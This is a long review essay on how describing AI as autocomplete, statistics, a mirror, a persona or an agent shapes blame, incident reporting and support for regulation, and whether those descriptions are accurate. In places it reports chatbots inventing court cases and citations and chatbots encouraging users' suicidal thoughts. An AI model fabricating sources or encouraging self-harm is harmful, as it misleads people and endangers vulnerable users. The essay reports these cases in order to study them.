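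For the mirror framing, the nearest evidence concerns models trained on a user's own writing, which reflect the user quite literally. *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave someone more credit for a good text if the LLM that produced it had been trained on that person's earlier work. For a harmful text, the extra training made no significant difference to how much they blamed the person, with a partial exception in China. Whether people who think of a chatbot as a mirror blame *themselves* more remains an open question.

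### Blame that the law cannot put on a machine

Some people blame the AI itself, but under current US law it is not a legal person and cannot bear fault or pay damages. To study what happens to that blame in court, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 US adults each act as a juror in two of four cases: a faked kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Of the 190 who passed the attention checks, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

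The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors in the manuscript case had each first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They handled the AI's 15% in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juror who gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Juror who scaled everyone up | 12% | 47% | 41% |
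| Juror who raised the victim and user and lowered the company | 25% | 30% | 45% |

Scaling up means multiplying each remaining share by 100 ÷ (100 − 15) so that the shares add up to 100% again. Whether this juror let blame "leak" to the victim or the user depends on how much of its AI's fault the company should absorb. Blame leaked in 71 of 97 divisions (73%) if the company should absorb all of it, as an employer does for an employee, and in 26 of 95 (27%) if proportional scaling is acceptable. The percentages differ because of a moral and legal disagreement that more data would not settle.

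Even a small shift of blame onto the victim can matter, because under contributory negligence a victim who bears any fault receives no compensation. But some of the shift may be ordinary inconsistency in how people divide fault, since no comparison group divided it twice without learning about the AI's legal status.

Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI, so their results bear on the agent framing only indirectly. If the framing leads people to blame AI, some of that blame may fall on users and victims. The jurors' comments show different ways of assigning blame. In the data-loss case, one juror gave the AI 65% of the fault and declined to "put separate blame on Z Inc.", the company. Another gave the AI 35% but reasoned that it could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

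Jurors who saw more agency or feeling in the AI they used every day assigned slightly more fault to the AI in the cases, but neither correlation (0.12 and 0.11) was clearly different from zero. Epstein and colleagues found a much stronger link in an earlier part of their study, where people who saw the art-making AI as more human-like also held it more responsible (4.75 against 3.03). The difference may be because they asked about the AI in the story. Blame may depend less on what people think of AI in general than on what they think of the system they are judging.

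### Would a different explanation produce more reports?

None of these experiments gave participants something to report or a way to report it. A search of preprints found no study that varied how people understood AI and then counted reports, complaints or flagged errors, though one may exist in a journal.

Two older lines of research suggest how the persona framing might affect blame and reporting. In *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Moon and Carney found that people rated the performance of a computer they had worked with more favorably when that computer asked the questions than when they answered on paper or on another machine. A chatbot that asks whether its answer helped is in a similar position, and a user who thinks of it as a character may be more reluctant to say no. But in *Blame the Bot* (2022), Crolic and colleagues found that customers who were already angry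 were less satisfied and thought less of the company when its service chatbot was more human-like, apparently because they had expected more of it. Anger might produce more complaints, but dissatisfied people don't always complain, and most people who find a false citation probably aren't furious.

The design of the reporting system may affect whether users report a failure more than the explanation does. According to *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), the feedback menus of AI products always offered categories for poor output, such as irrelevance or inaccuracy, but only sometimes for harm or bias. Some products had a separate "Report" option away from the usual feedback buttons, where users might not look for it. A user who correctly recognizes a harm can therefore find no category for it, or conclude that the company doesn't want to know.

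Users who notice a failure, judge it harmful and hold the company responsible can still be discouraged or prevented from reporting it. In interviews for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), a few users of AI companions described trying to report harm. One got a "wall of legalese" from a Replika moderator, who suggested that the user had probably tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Another left the companion service Nomi.AI because its developers became confrontational with people who raised problems. Technical faults kept a third from posting at all. These are only a few accounts, and they give only the users' side.

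A structured reporting form can help people say what went wrong. In *WeAudit* (2025), 31 of 45 users said that the structure of a reporting portal helped them express their thoughts and understand the harm. The portal's questions included why an output was harmful and to whom. In about 80% of cases, other people who checked the reports said they could see why the reporter found the output harmful. The study didn't compare the portal with a plain text box, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

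A direct test of framing would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give everyone the same chatbot with some planted errors, randomly assign each person one of the five explanations, and put a report button next to each answer. They should count reports of right answers as well as wrong ones, because an explanation that makes people flag everything would make the useful reports hard to find. They could also ask people who noticed an error but didn't report it why they didn't, and compare the reasons across explanations.

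### Who files incident reports today

Public databases of AI incidents contain few reports from the people harmed. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted the incidents in two of the best-known databases. They found 1,460 in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also lists 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm.

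Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, but few do. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors, and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors who corresponded with the people who run the database said they submit an incident when they come across an article about one. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) add in *From Incidents to Insights* that the most prolific submitters are current or former editors of the database. The OECD monitor instead uses software to gather news articles and language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. It treats articles that appear more than four days apart as possibly separate events, so it can count one incident several times.

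Both databases therefore depend on journalists. If public explanations affect what enters them, they may do so largely by changing what editors consider news. In 2023, a chatbot inventing a court case was news. An editor who now sees invention as normal for autocomplete might not run a similar story. This is speculation, and editors' interest doesn't affect the thousands of invented citations that Damien Charlotin has logged, because those come from court decisions.

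Even when people know who is responsible for an AI failure, they may not get a response. Richards and colleagues examined 962 incidents and found that only 48 had a report tagged as a response. Only five of the tagged reports were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest included reactions from campaigners and quotes that journalists had obtained. In the quotes, companies often blamed a third party or the user. When a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said that customers could adjust it.

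Incidents in which one organization both built and ran the AI made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents that drew a response. Some of the strongest public reactions were to deepfakes by unknown makers, including a New Jersey school case in which parents, police and legislators became involved. So public action may depend less on holding a particular company answerable than the five steps suggest. The database relies too heavily on press coverage for these percentages to describe AI incidents in general.

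The few legal duties to report AI failures fall on companies. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found such duties only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. The two state laws cover only a handful of leading developers and the most serious events, and they do not require the reports to be made public. An ordinary user's bad experience with a chatbot would rarely qualify.

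### Which harms go uncounted

Mengesha and colleagues argue that an incident is most likely to reach a database if it is sudden, dramatic, and obviously caused by AI, and if it happens to an English speaker with the means to complain. A credit-scoring model that penalizes certain neighborhoods in a country where few people speak English is unlikely to reach one, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

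They illustrate the gap with conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. After removing duplicates and general news features, they found one individual case in the OECD monitor for 2024 and three for 2025. They estimate that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Most of these will not have ended in injury. The estimates are also rough, because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, but no plausible correction would bring them near the monitor's counts.

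The same estimates show why a rising count is hard to interpret. The number of conversations that went badly rose, but the total number in which people sought this kind of support roughly tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to about a third.

Harms that build up slowly are especially easy to miss. A child who treats a chatbot as her closest friend, for example, may see nothing to report. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children. Sexualized depiction was the most common specific harm, with 316 cases, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. They warn against concluding that dependence is the rarer problem, since it develops in private and seldom produces a single event to report.

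Reports from users and families can include some of what the news misses. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analyzed 185 accounts that people sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends or others wrote 90. Clinicians judged that 102 accounts described delusional beliefs, and 47 of those included a belief that the AI was conscious. Four accounts, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

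These people chose to report harm, and nobody verified their accounts, so the figures can't show how common such harm is or whether chatbots caused it. The count of beliefs in AI consciousness calls for particular caution because the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had said the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person".

We can learn more about reporting from the difference between the first-hand and second-hand accounts. About 60% of the second-hand accounts described a loss of insight, meaning that the person no longer recognized that something was wrong, compared with 22% of the first-hand ones. Relatives may have written about more severe cases. But people who have lost insight are also unlikely to report the problem themselves, however well someone explained chatbots to them, so a report then depends on what the people around them notice.

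## Do descriptions of AI change what people want from government?

Bad news about AI seems to make people slightly more supportive of regulating it. Most policy experiments have tested descriptions of AI as good or bad, so nobody yet knows whether people want different laws after hearing that AI is autocomplete, a mirror or an agent.

A public message can describe what AI is, give people a reason to worry about it, or both. "AI uses as much electricity as a country" gives a reason to worry without describing what AI is. "AI predicts the next word" is a description that people may find reassuring or alarming. Many messages do both, such as "AI amplifies society's biases," which describes how AI works and presents the result as harmful. An experiment with that sentence can't show which part changed people's minds.

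### Good news and bad news

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to read a positive message about AI and the environment, a negative one, or nothing. The positive message was about saving energy, mainly in buildings, and the negative one was about AI's electricity use. Participants then gave their opinions on scales from −100 to 100.

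| Opinion | Effect of positive message | Effect of negative message |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The messages changed beliefs much more than they changed support for regulation. People who read nothing already leaned toward regulation, with an average of 41.7, and the negative message added only about five points. That result depends on the researchers' use of a one-sided test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction and gave p = 0.027. The choice is legitimate because they registered the prediction in advance, but a two-sided test would give about 0.054. The abstract also reports that the positive message lowered support for regulation, but that effect missed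 the usual 0.05 threshold even on the one-sided test (p = 0.069).

Support for subsidies rose more, probably because the positive message and the subsidy were both about energy in buildings. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference. People who read a message rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment than people who read none, perhaps because they had not thought about the subject before.

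In a 2025 experiment in *Science Communication*, about 3,000 US adults read a mock news article of just over 400 words on AI's benefits, a similar one on its risks, or neither. On seven-point scales, the article on risks lowered support for developing AI further by 0.67 points and raised support for federal regulation by 0.21. The article on benefits raised support for development by 0.24 but didn't reduce support for regulation. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but couldn't apply this filter to the control group, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. Everyone, including the control group, first read that AI is the ability of computers to "learn and act like humans", so the experiment can't show the effect of that description.

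In both experiments, bad news about AI slightly raised support for regulation, and good news didn't reliably lower it. People may see no conflict between expecting AI to improve health care and wanting AI to be regulated.

An earlier experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), used one-sentence descriptions of AI. Some participants read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" version), and others read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity (the "Pandora's box" version). Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing movie robots had no effect by themselves, but they changed how people responded to the sentences.

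Lawmakers may respond to different things than the public does. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, and others offered neutral facts with a fact sheet. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with an email that only introduced the organization, and facts did about as well. Engagement meant clicking a link, registering or attending, so the experiment measured attention, not votes.

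Some critics fear that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* and found no such effect. People who had read apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present problems, according to the University of Zurich. However, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that everyday worries are more likely to mobilize people for regulation. Both claims could be true, since extinction warnings could leave people's other concerns intact without moving them to act.

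### Crime as a virus or a beast

The best-known experiments on whether describing what something is changes people's views on policy are about crime. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky first asked 28 people how to deal with a real virus infecting a city or a real beast preying on it. People wanted to find the source of the virus and prevent its spread, and to hunt the beast and cage or kill it.

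Other participants then read about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. The text called crime either a virus or a beast and was otherwise the same. Most people in both groups wanted the city to respond with enforcement, such as more policing, but the share was higher among those who had read about a beast. The effect reappeared when the two texts differed by a single word. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* that it also held when people chose from a list of solutions. Very few of those participants thought the metaphor had played an important part in their decision.

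*When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) challenged this result. The original experiments had no group that read a text without the metaphor, so they couldn't show whether the beast metaphor raised support for enforcement, the virus metaphor lowered it, or both. The text also contained other metaphors, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", which could have supported either one. Steen and colleagues added a version without a metaphor and, in some of their four experiments, asked for people's preferences before they read anything. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever version they read.

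Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first experiments, so researchers needed to re-measure what people thought of each solution. With updated measurements, they found the effect again in two experiments. *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found it. The effect may well be real, but it is small enough to disappear when researchers change the text or how they classify the answers.

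Another reason to expect little effect from the AI framings is that some of them don't suggest an obvious remedy. "Beast" and "virus" each suggest one, and people agreed on what it was. Describing AI as an agent might suggest containment, and describing it as a mirror might suggest fixing the data, but describing it as autocomplete doesn't suggest a clear government response.

### Patterns, echoes and amplifiers

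The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that tests messages for advocates, has come closest to running such an experiment on AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) surveyed 7,867 US adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. It randomly assigned people in each wave to read one of several short texts or nothing. The table includes only the texts that relate to what AI is.

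| What people read about AI | Nearest framing | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| It is a computer process for finding patterns in data | Statistics, close | Not enough by itself to convey that AI can be biased |
| The same, but adding that it isn't aware or conscious | Statistics, close | Less focus on AI as conscious, in a pilot survey and focus groups |
| People are involved at every stage | None | 4% to 6% less agreement that AI doesn't need humans |
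| It echoes society's biases | Mirror, loose | No clear effect |
| It echoes the biases and interests of powerful people | Mirror, loose | 6.5% more agreement that biased generative AI causes harm |
| It amplifies society's biases | Mirror, loose | 4% less agreement that AI is unbiased |

The echo description only loosely presents AI as a mirror, because it describes AI as reflecting society's biases, not the user's own words. The last three texts also included the claim that AI causes harm, so they were partly bad news about AI.

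Participants in these surveys also rated policies, which in the first wave included a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and independent audits of training data. FrameWorks had randomly given some people a statistics-like definition of AI and others none, so asking both groups about regulation allowed the comparison that is missing elsewhere. But the published results cover only beliefs about bias and human involvement. The definition may have made no difference to policy support, since organizations tend to publish the effects they find, but the omission could have another cause.

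A search found no other experiments that described AI as a tool, autocomplete or an agent and then reported the effect on support for regulation. Evidence on related questions suggests any effect would be small. Hou and colleagues, for example, found that replacing human-like wording with plain wording barely changed opinions about AI.

In interviews and focus groups, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading the "not conscious" definition, they seemed reassured and began to talk about AI as something people can control. FrameWorks Institute counts this as a success because it wants the public to focus on bias and injustice. An expert who thinks AI could escape human control would count it as a failure, especially since a system may not need consciousness to do so. FrameWorks also warns that the definition may make AI seem objective and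 error-free, and advises advocates to combine it with an explanation of biased data.

This suggests that the statistics framing could change which rules people want more than how much regulation they want. People may lose interest in limits on the most advanced systems if the framing makes a takeover seem absurd, and they may want audits if it draws attention to data. An experiment that averaged support across all policies could miss both effects.

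The surveys also started before ChatGPT's release and ended within a few months of it, so their participants had little experience of chatbots. The FrameWorks Institute still recommends the pattern-finding definition in its August 2026 toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, and advises communicators to avoid metaphors that imply AI "thinks" or "decides" on its own.

### Who wants AI slowed down or banned?

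Without experiments, the next best evidence is the correlation between people's beliefs and their support for regulation. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. On seven-point scales, average support was 4.79 for slowing AI development and 4.71 for banning certain advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans.

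The table shows how support differed between people who were one standard deviation apart on each belief but alike on the others and on things like age and politics. The differences are also in standard deviations.

| Belief | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is risky | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| AI technologies deserve trust | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| AI companies deserve trust | −0.14 | No clear link |
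| Government can be trusted to regulate AI | +0.16 | +0.12 |

Perceived risk had by far the strongest link. Adding it to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 20–28% to 46%. Some of that increase is circular, because one of the four risk questions asked whether AI is likely to cause human extinction, and someone who says yes is very likely to support a ban.

The result for trust in government also calls for caution, because before any adjustment such trust had almost no relationship with support for either policy (correlations of −0.05 and −0.01). People who trust the government tend to trust AI and its makers too, and the positive link appears only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in AI and its makers.

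These figures allow a rough guess at what a framing could do. Converted back into points on the seven-point scales, each extra point of perceived risk went with

0.49 × (1.56 ÷ 1.62) ≈ 0.47

extra points of support for slowing AI, where 1.56 and 1.62 are the standard deviations of support and perceived risk. Suppose that an agent explanation raised perceived risk by half a point, which is about how much Chen and colleagues' companion video raised ratings of LLMs' abilities. If the whole link were causal, support for slowing AI would rise by about a quarter of a point. That is close to the effect of the article on AI's risks, which set out to alarm people. A neutral account of how AI works would probably do less.

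*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. In every country, people on average agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was higher among those who saw AI as a high risk and among those who knew more about it. Unlike in the American survey, trust in technology firms made no clear difference. However, agreeing that AI "requires regulation" is a much milder position than wanting to slow or ban it.

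The link between knowledge of AI and support for regulation is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain AI, because it suggests that informed people don't dismiss the need for rules. But it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them want more regulation, since people who already worry about AI may read more about it. The survey also doesn't show whether better-informed people think of AI as statistics, as an agent or as something else.

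Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment in which people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was stronger among people who found AI's effects on society unpredictable. Describing AI as an agent might encourage that view, since an agent can choose actions nobody expected. But the experiment varied the proposals, not the description of AI, so the link between finding AI unpredictable and preferring safety remains a correlation.

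### How an analogy reaches the law

Descriptions of AI can also affect the law without changing public opinion, by persuading a judge or the people who draft a bill. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, a review by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, several of which correspond to the framings discussed here, and lists the policy questions that each one highlights.

| Analogy in the review | Nearest framing | What it draws attention to |
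|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matcher ("autocomplete on steroids") | Autocomplete and statistics | Bias, lack of true understanding, fundamental limits |
| Mirror to humanity | Mirror | Society's flaws, possibly instead of the technology's |
| Companion | Persona, loosely | Privacy, deception, too much trust |
| Agent | Agent | Goals and incentives, harmful interactions between systems |
| Tool | None | Reliability and engineering |

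The last column is Maas's reading of expert and public debate. He did not measure how the analogies affect anyone.

One of his cases concerns who pays when a chatbot spreads a falsehood. For example, a chatbot might falsely tell a user that a local dentist lost her license for fraud, and the dentist might sue the company that runs the chatbot. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provided, which is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The court would therefore have to decide who provided the sentence about the dentist.

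The company may have some protection if the judge accepts that a chatbot is like a search engine, which helps users find what others wrote. But if the judge decides that the chatbot composed something new, the company counts as an "information content provider" and is responsible for the falsehood. LawAI points out that this second reading would make many chatbots much less profitable, because their output is so often false.

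The company's lawyers would presumably prefer the mirror framing, which presents the output as other people's words. The dentist's lawyers might prefer the persona or agent framing, in which the system produces its own. Either side could use the autocomplete framing. The company could argue that the likely next words come from what people have written, and the dentist could reply that no person ever wrote this sentence, so nobody else can have provided it. In 2023, the Supreme Court decided two cases that might have clarified how far Section 230 extends to algorithms' recommendations, but it left the question open.

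An analogy that rests on a false factual claim is wrong in a fairly ordinary sense, although Maas maintains that analogies can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. Another of his own examples suggests this. Artists suing the makers of image generators called the generators "collage tools" that store compressed copies of the training pictures. Critics answered that the models store no such copies and are more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. Whether a model contains copies is a factual question, and the answer could decide whether the company has infringed copyright.

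### From "artificial" to "super"

In September 2026, President Trump urged the United Nations General Assembly to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He described it as a race, telling world leaders that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) argues that such language misdirects public concern and derails regulation. Sinha also points out that "artificial intelligence" was partly a branding decision. The computer scientist John McCarthy chose the term in 1955, largely to set his proposed workshop apart from cybernetics, the leading approach at the time.

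No one seems to have tested how the new name affects support for regulation, and it could raise support among some people and lower it among others. Trump argues that winning matters more when the technology is more powerful. But Americans in Bullock and colleagues' survey leaned toward banning the development of AI smarter than humans, with average support of 4.66 out of 7. A name that implies such AI might therefore make people more likely to support stopping it.

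## Are "autocomplete", "just statistics" and "mirror" accurate descriptions?

All three descriptions are partly true, but each can leave a listener believing something false about current systems. An expert who wants to use them in good faith has to consider both what is true in them and what listeners may wrongly conclude.

A short account of an LLM has to leave most things out, so omission alone doesn't make it dishonest. An honest simplification should meet three conditions:

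- It is literally true.
- The conclusions a layperson draws from it are true.
- The speaker says where it stops holding.

The second condition applies to what Joseph Heath calls "highbrow misinformation". Kelsey Piper's essay for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), explains that Heath coined the term for claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers. Such claims are seldom false as worded but leave people misinformed.

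*Beyond Anthropomorphism* (So, Cheng and Murthy, 2026) offers some support for the third condition. It argues that every metaphor is partial, and that a useful one for LLMs would make the differences from humans as obvious as the similarities and signal how the system might fail. The argument is about chat interfaces, but a newspaper article can do the same in a sentence. Stating a limit can also fix a description that would otherwise fail the second condition, because it stops listeners from drawing the false conclusion.

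Only experiments can show what laypeople conclude from these descriptions, and the results can be surprising. For example, Chen and colleagues' video about next-word prediction did not lower people's opinion of LLMs' intelligence. But writers who favor these descriptions have published the conclusions they draw from them, so anyone can check those conclusions.

### The case for "autocomplete"

The best-known version of the autocomplete framing is the "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random). In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that language pairs form with meaning, that a model trained only on text has access only to the form, and that the reader supplies the meaning. People understand each other by working out a speaker's beliefs and intentions, and they do the same when they read text by someone they have never met. In one of the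 paper's examples, GPT-3 produced a biography of a Russian mercenary leader, with a birth year and military postings that a reader would naturally assume someone had looked up.

The argument explains *Varghese* well, and it supports a warning that still holds: well-formed text is not evidence that its contents are true.

Other statements go further. In a June 2025 *Atlantic* article quoted by The Argument, Tyler Austin Harper described LLMs as "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another" and concluded that they are not smart in any recognizably human sense. Emily Bender told an audience at Harvey Mudd College that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared LLMs to a Magic 8 Ball, according to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*.

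The claim about chance can be tested if it is taken literally. Someone who guesses on 20 questions with four options each will get five right on average, and has about one chance in 600 million of getting 18 or more. A system that regularly scores that well is not guessing. A process can also be reliably right without aiming at truth, as a thermometer is. Bender may mean only that nothing in the process aims at truth, but that would not make the correct answers a matter of chance. Training on text strengthens whatever helps a model predict it, which often includes knowledge of facts.

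### Training, output and what happens in between

"Autocomplete" could describe how developers train a model, how the model outputs text, or how it computes what to output next. People who argue about the word often mean different things by it.

"Autocomplete" accurately describes the first stage of training, which adjusts the model toward better predictions but doesn't prescribe how to arrive at them. A store of common phrases would be enough to predict some sentences, but for others it helps to represent something about the subject. For example, representing something about professors and grades helps to continue "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*.

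Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a reply to the debate over Piper's essay, argues that "just a next-token predictor" confuses the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution selected humans for surviving and reproducing, yet a person doing arithmetic is thinking about neither. The post also draws on a theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, which would make people predictors too. The comparison with evolution doesn't depend on that theory, but it only shows that the training goal doesn't determine what goes on inside a system, not that the system thinks.

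The post's best example of what the word "autocomplete" leaves out is how Claude, Anthropic's LLM, predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is literally next-token prediction. But to do it, the model tracks how many characters the line already has and compares that count with the expected width. It represents these numbers as positions along a spiral in six dimensions.

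The autocomplete framing is also accurate about output, because LLMs generally produce one token at a time. But this tells us less than it seems to, because the probability of *any* line of text can be written as a product:

*P*(line) = *P*(word 1) × *P*(word 2, given word 1) × *P*(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × ...

A model that outputs one word at a time may or may not plan ahead. For example, a poet might toss a coin to decide whether her next line will end in "rabbit" or "habit", then write either "Hungry as a rabbit" or "Snacking was his habit". Her line starts with "Hungry" half the time and "Snacking" half the time, and the first word determines the rest. A program that picks one word at a time with those probabilities would produce the same lines equally often, without choosing the ending first. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it plans.

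### A rhyme chosen before the line

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, completed a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's researchers had expected it to improvise until the end of the line and then look for a word that both rhymed and made sense. Instead, activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" was already present at the line break, before the model began the second line.

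A pattern might be active without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers tested this by changing it. When they suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. In a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended in the word whose pattern they had added 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the change worked only at the line break, several words before the rhyme.

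The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some. Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short texts.

Experiments on openly available models have given mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that altering activity at the last word of the first line could redirect the rhyme in every model, but altering it at the line break worked in only some. The line break is the stronger test, since the last word determines the rhyme in any case. In a test outside poetry, the same paper found that altering a model to favor a particular noun as its answer also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" beforehand. This happened in all 23 models, so the choice of article depended on a word still to come.

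In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) altered the larger Qwen-3 models to redirect them to a different rhyme. When they removed the alteration and gave a model back the words it had written before the new rhyme, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The model had apparently picked a new ending without doing much to lead up to it, whereas Claude seemed to write toward its planned word.

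The line break's role in rhyming is still disputed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that larger models hold information about the rhyme there. But in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a September test of open models, tampering at the line break did not affect the rhyme in any of them. Both results could be right, because a model can hold information at one point in the text without using it there.

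The evidence that LLMs plan ahead is good for Claude 3.5 Haiku and patchier for LLMs in general. One clear case refutes the claim that a next-word predictor can't look ahead, but it doesn't justify telling the public that chatbots always plan what they write.

### From likely answers to successful ones

Later training also changes what the model's probabilities are for. Suppose 90% of the people who write about a certain puzzle give the same wrong answer and 10% give the right one. A perfect predictor of that text would give the wrong answer a probability of 0.9. Now suppose developers train the model on the puzzle itself, with a program that awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. If the model answers correctly with probability *q*, its expected score is

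1 × *q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = *q*

The score is highest when *q* is 1. Training on prediction preserves the common mistake, and training on success removes it.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe how models trained this way write out steps, test them, find errors and try again. They think the parrot metaphor suited LLMs that had learned only to predict text but now leads people to underestimate the technology. They also worry that the metaphor weakens demand for regulation, though nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

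The Argument illustrates the difference with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that had only the first stage of training. Given "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the text as if it came from a history book, with "and the first president ever to resign under fire". Current chatbots answer the question instead. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is also a very weak model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of later training.

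The essay also argues that chatbots can't just be producing likely words, because they can write deliberately surprising text on request. This argument is less convincing, because a request for something surprising makes surprising text likely to come next.

A reader objected in the comments that later training only shifts the model's predictions, that almost all of its information comes from the first stage of training, and that every LLM is therefore still a next-token predictor. The reader is right about the procedure and may be right about where the information comes from. But a prediction has to be about something, and after a model is trained to succeed at tasks, there is no existing text for its output to match. "Likely to come next" then means little more than "likely for this model to write", and the autocomplete description is literally true only in that weak sense.

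Its bigger problems are with the second condition.

| What a listener might conclude from "autocomplete" | True of current chatbots? |
|---|---|
| It can write false things as fluently as true ones | Yes |
| Asking it whether it's sure is a poor check | Often, though one that can look things up may catch its mistake |
| It never looks beyond the next word | No, at least not in every model |
| It can only give answers that are common in its training text | No |
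| It can only write, so it can't do anything by itself | No, if a program carries out its requests |

A speaker can prevent most of the false conclusions by adding that later training rewards success and that tools let the system act. Some critics of AI already limit where they apply these descriptions. Cybernetic Forests' *on flocks* moves away from the parrot comparison specifically for agentic systems and compares them to "stochastic flocks" instead. The change came after its writer saw a diagram of how the agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, work together.

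### What "just" adds to "statistics"

The statistics description is fairly accurate without the word "just". *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMs as statistical models that estimate the probability of long sequences of words. Training that rewards success complicates this description, but the model is still mathematical. The paper also concludes from the description that models tend to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. This gives users some idea of what to check.

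The "just" in "just statistics" can mean that there is no extra ingredient, such as a hidden person typing the replies. That is true, but only in the sense that a brain is just chemistry. It can also mean that an LLM can't do much more than people normally expect of statistics, such as finding averages and trends. This second meaning is a claim about capability, and a true account of the mechanism doesn't support it. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes how skeptics such as Gary Marcus moved from the first meaning to the second, arguing that because LLMs only approximate existing knowledge statistically, further development would soon bring diminishing returns.

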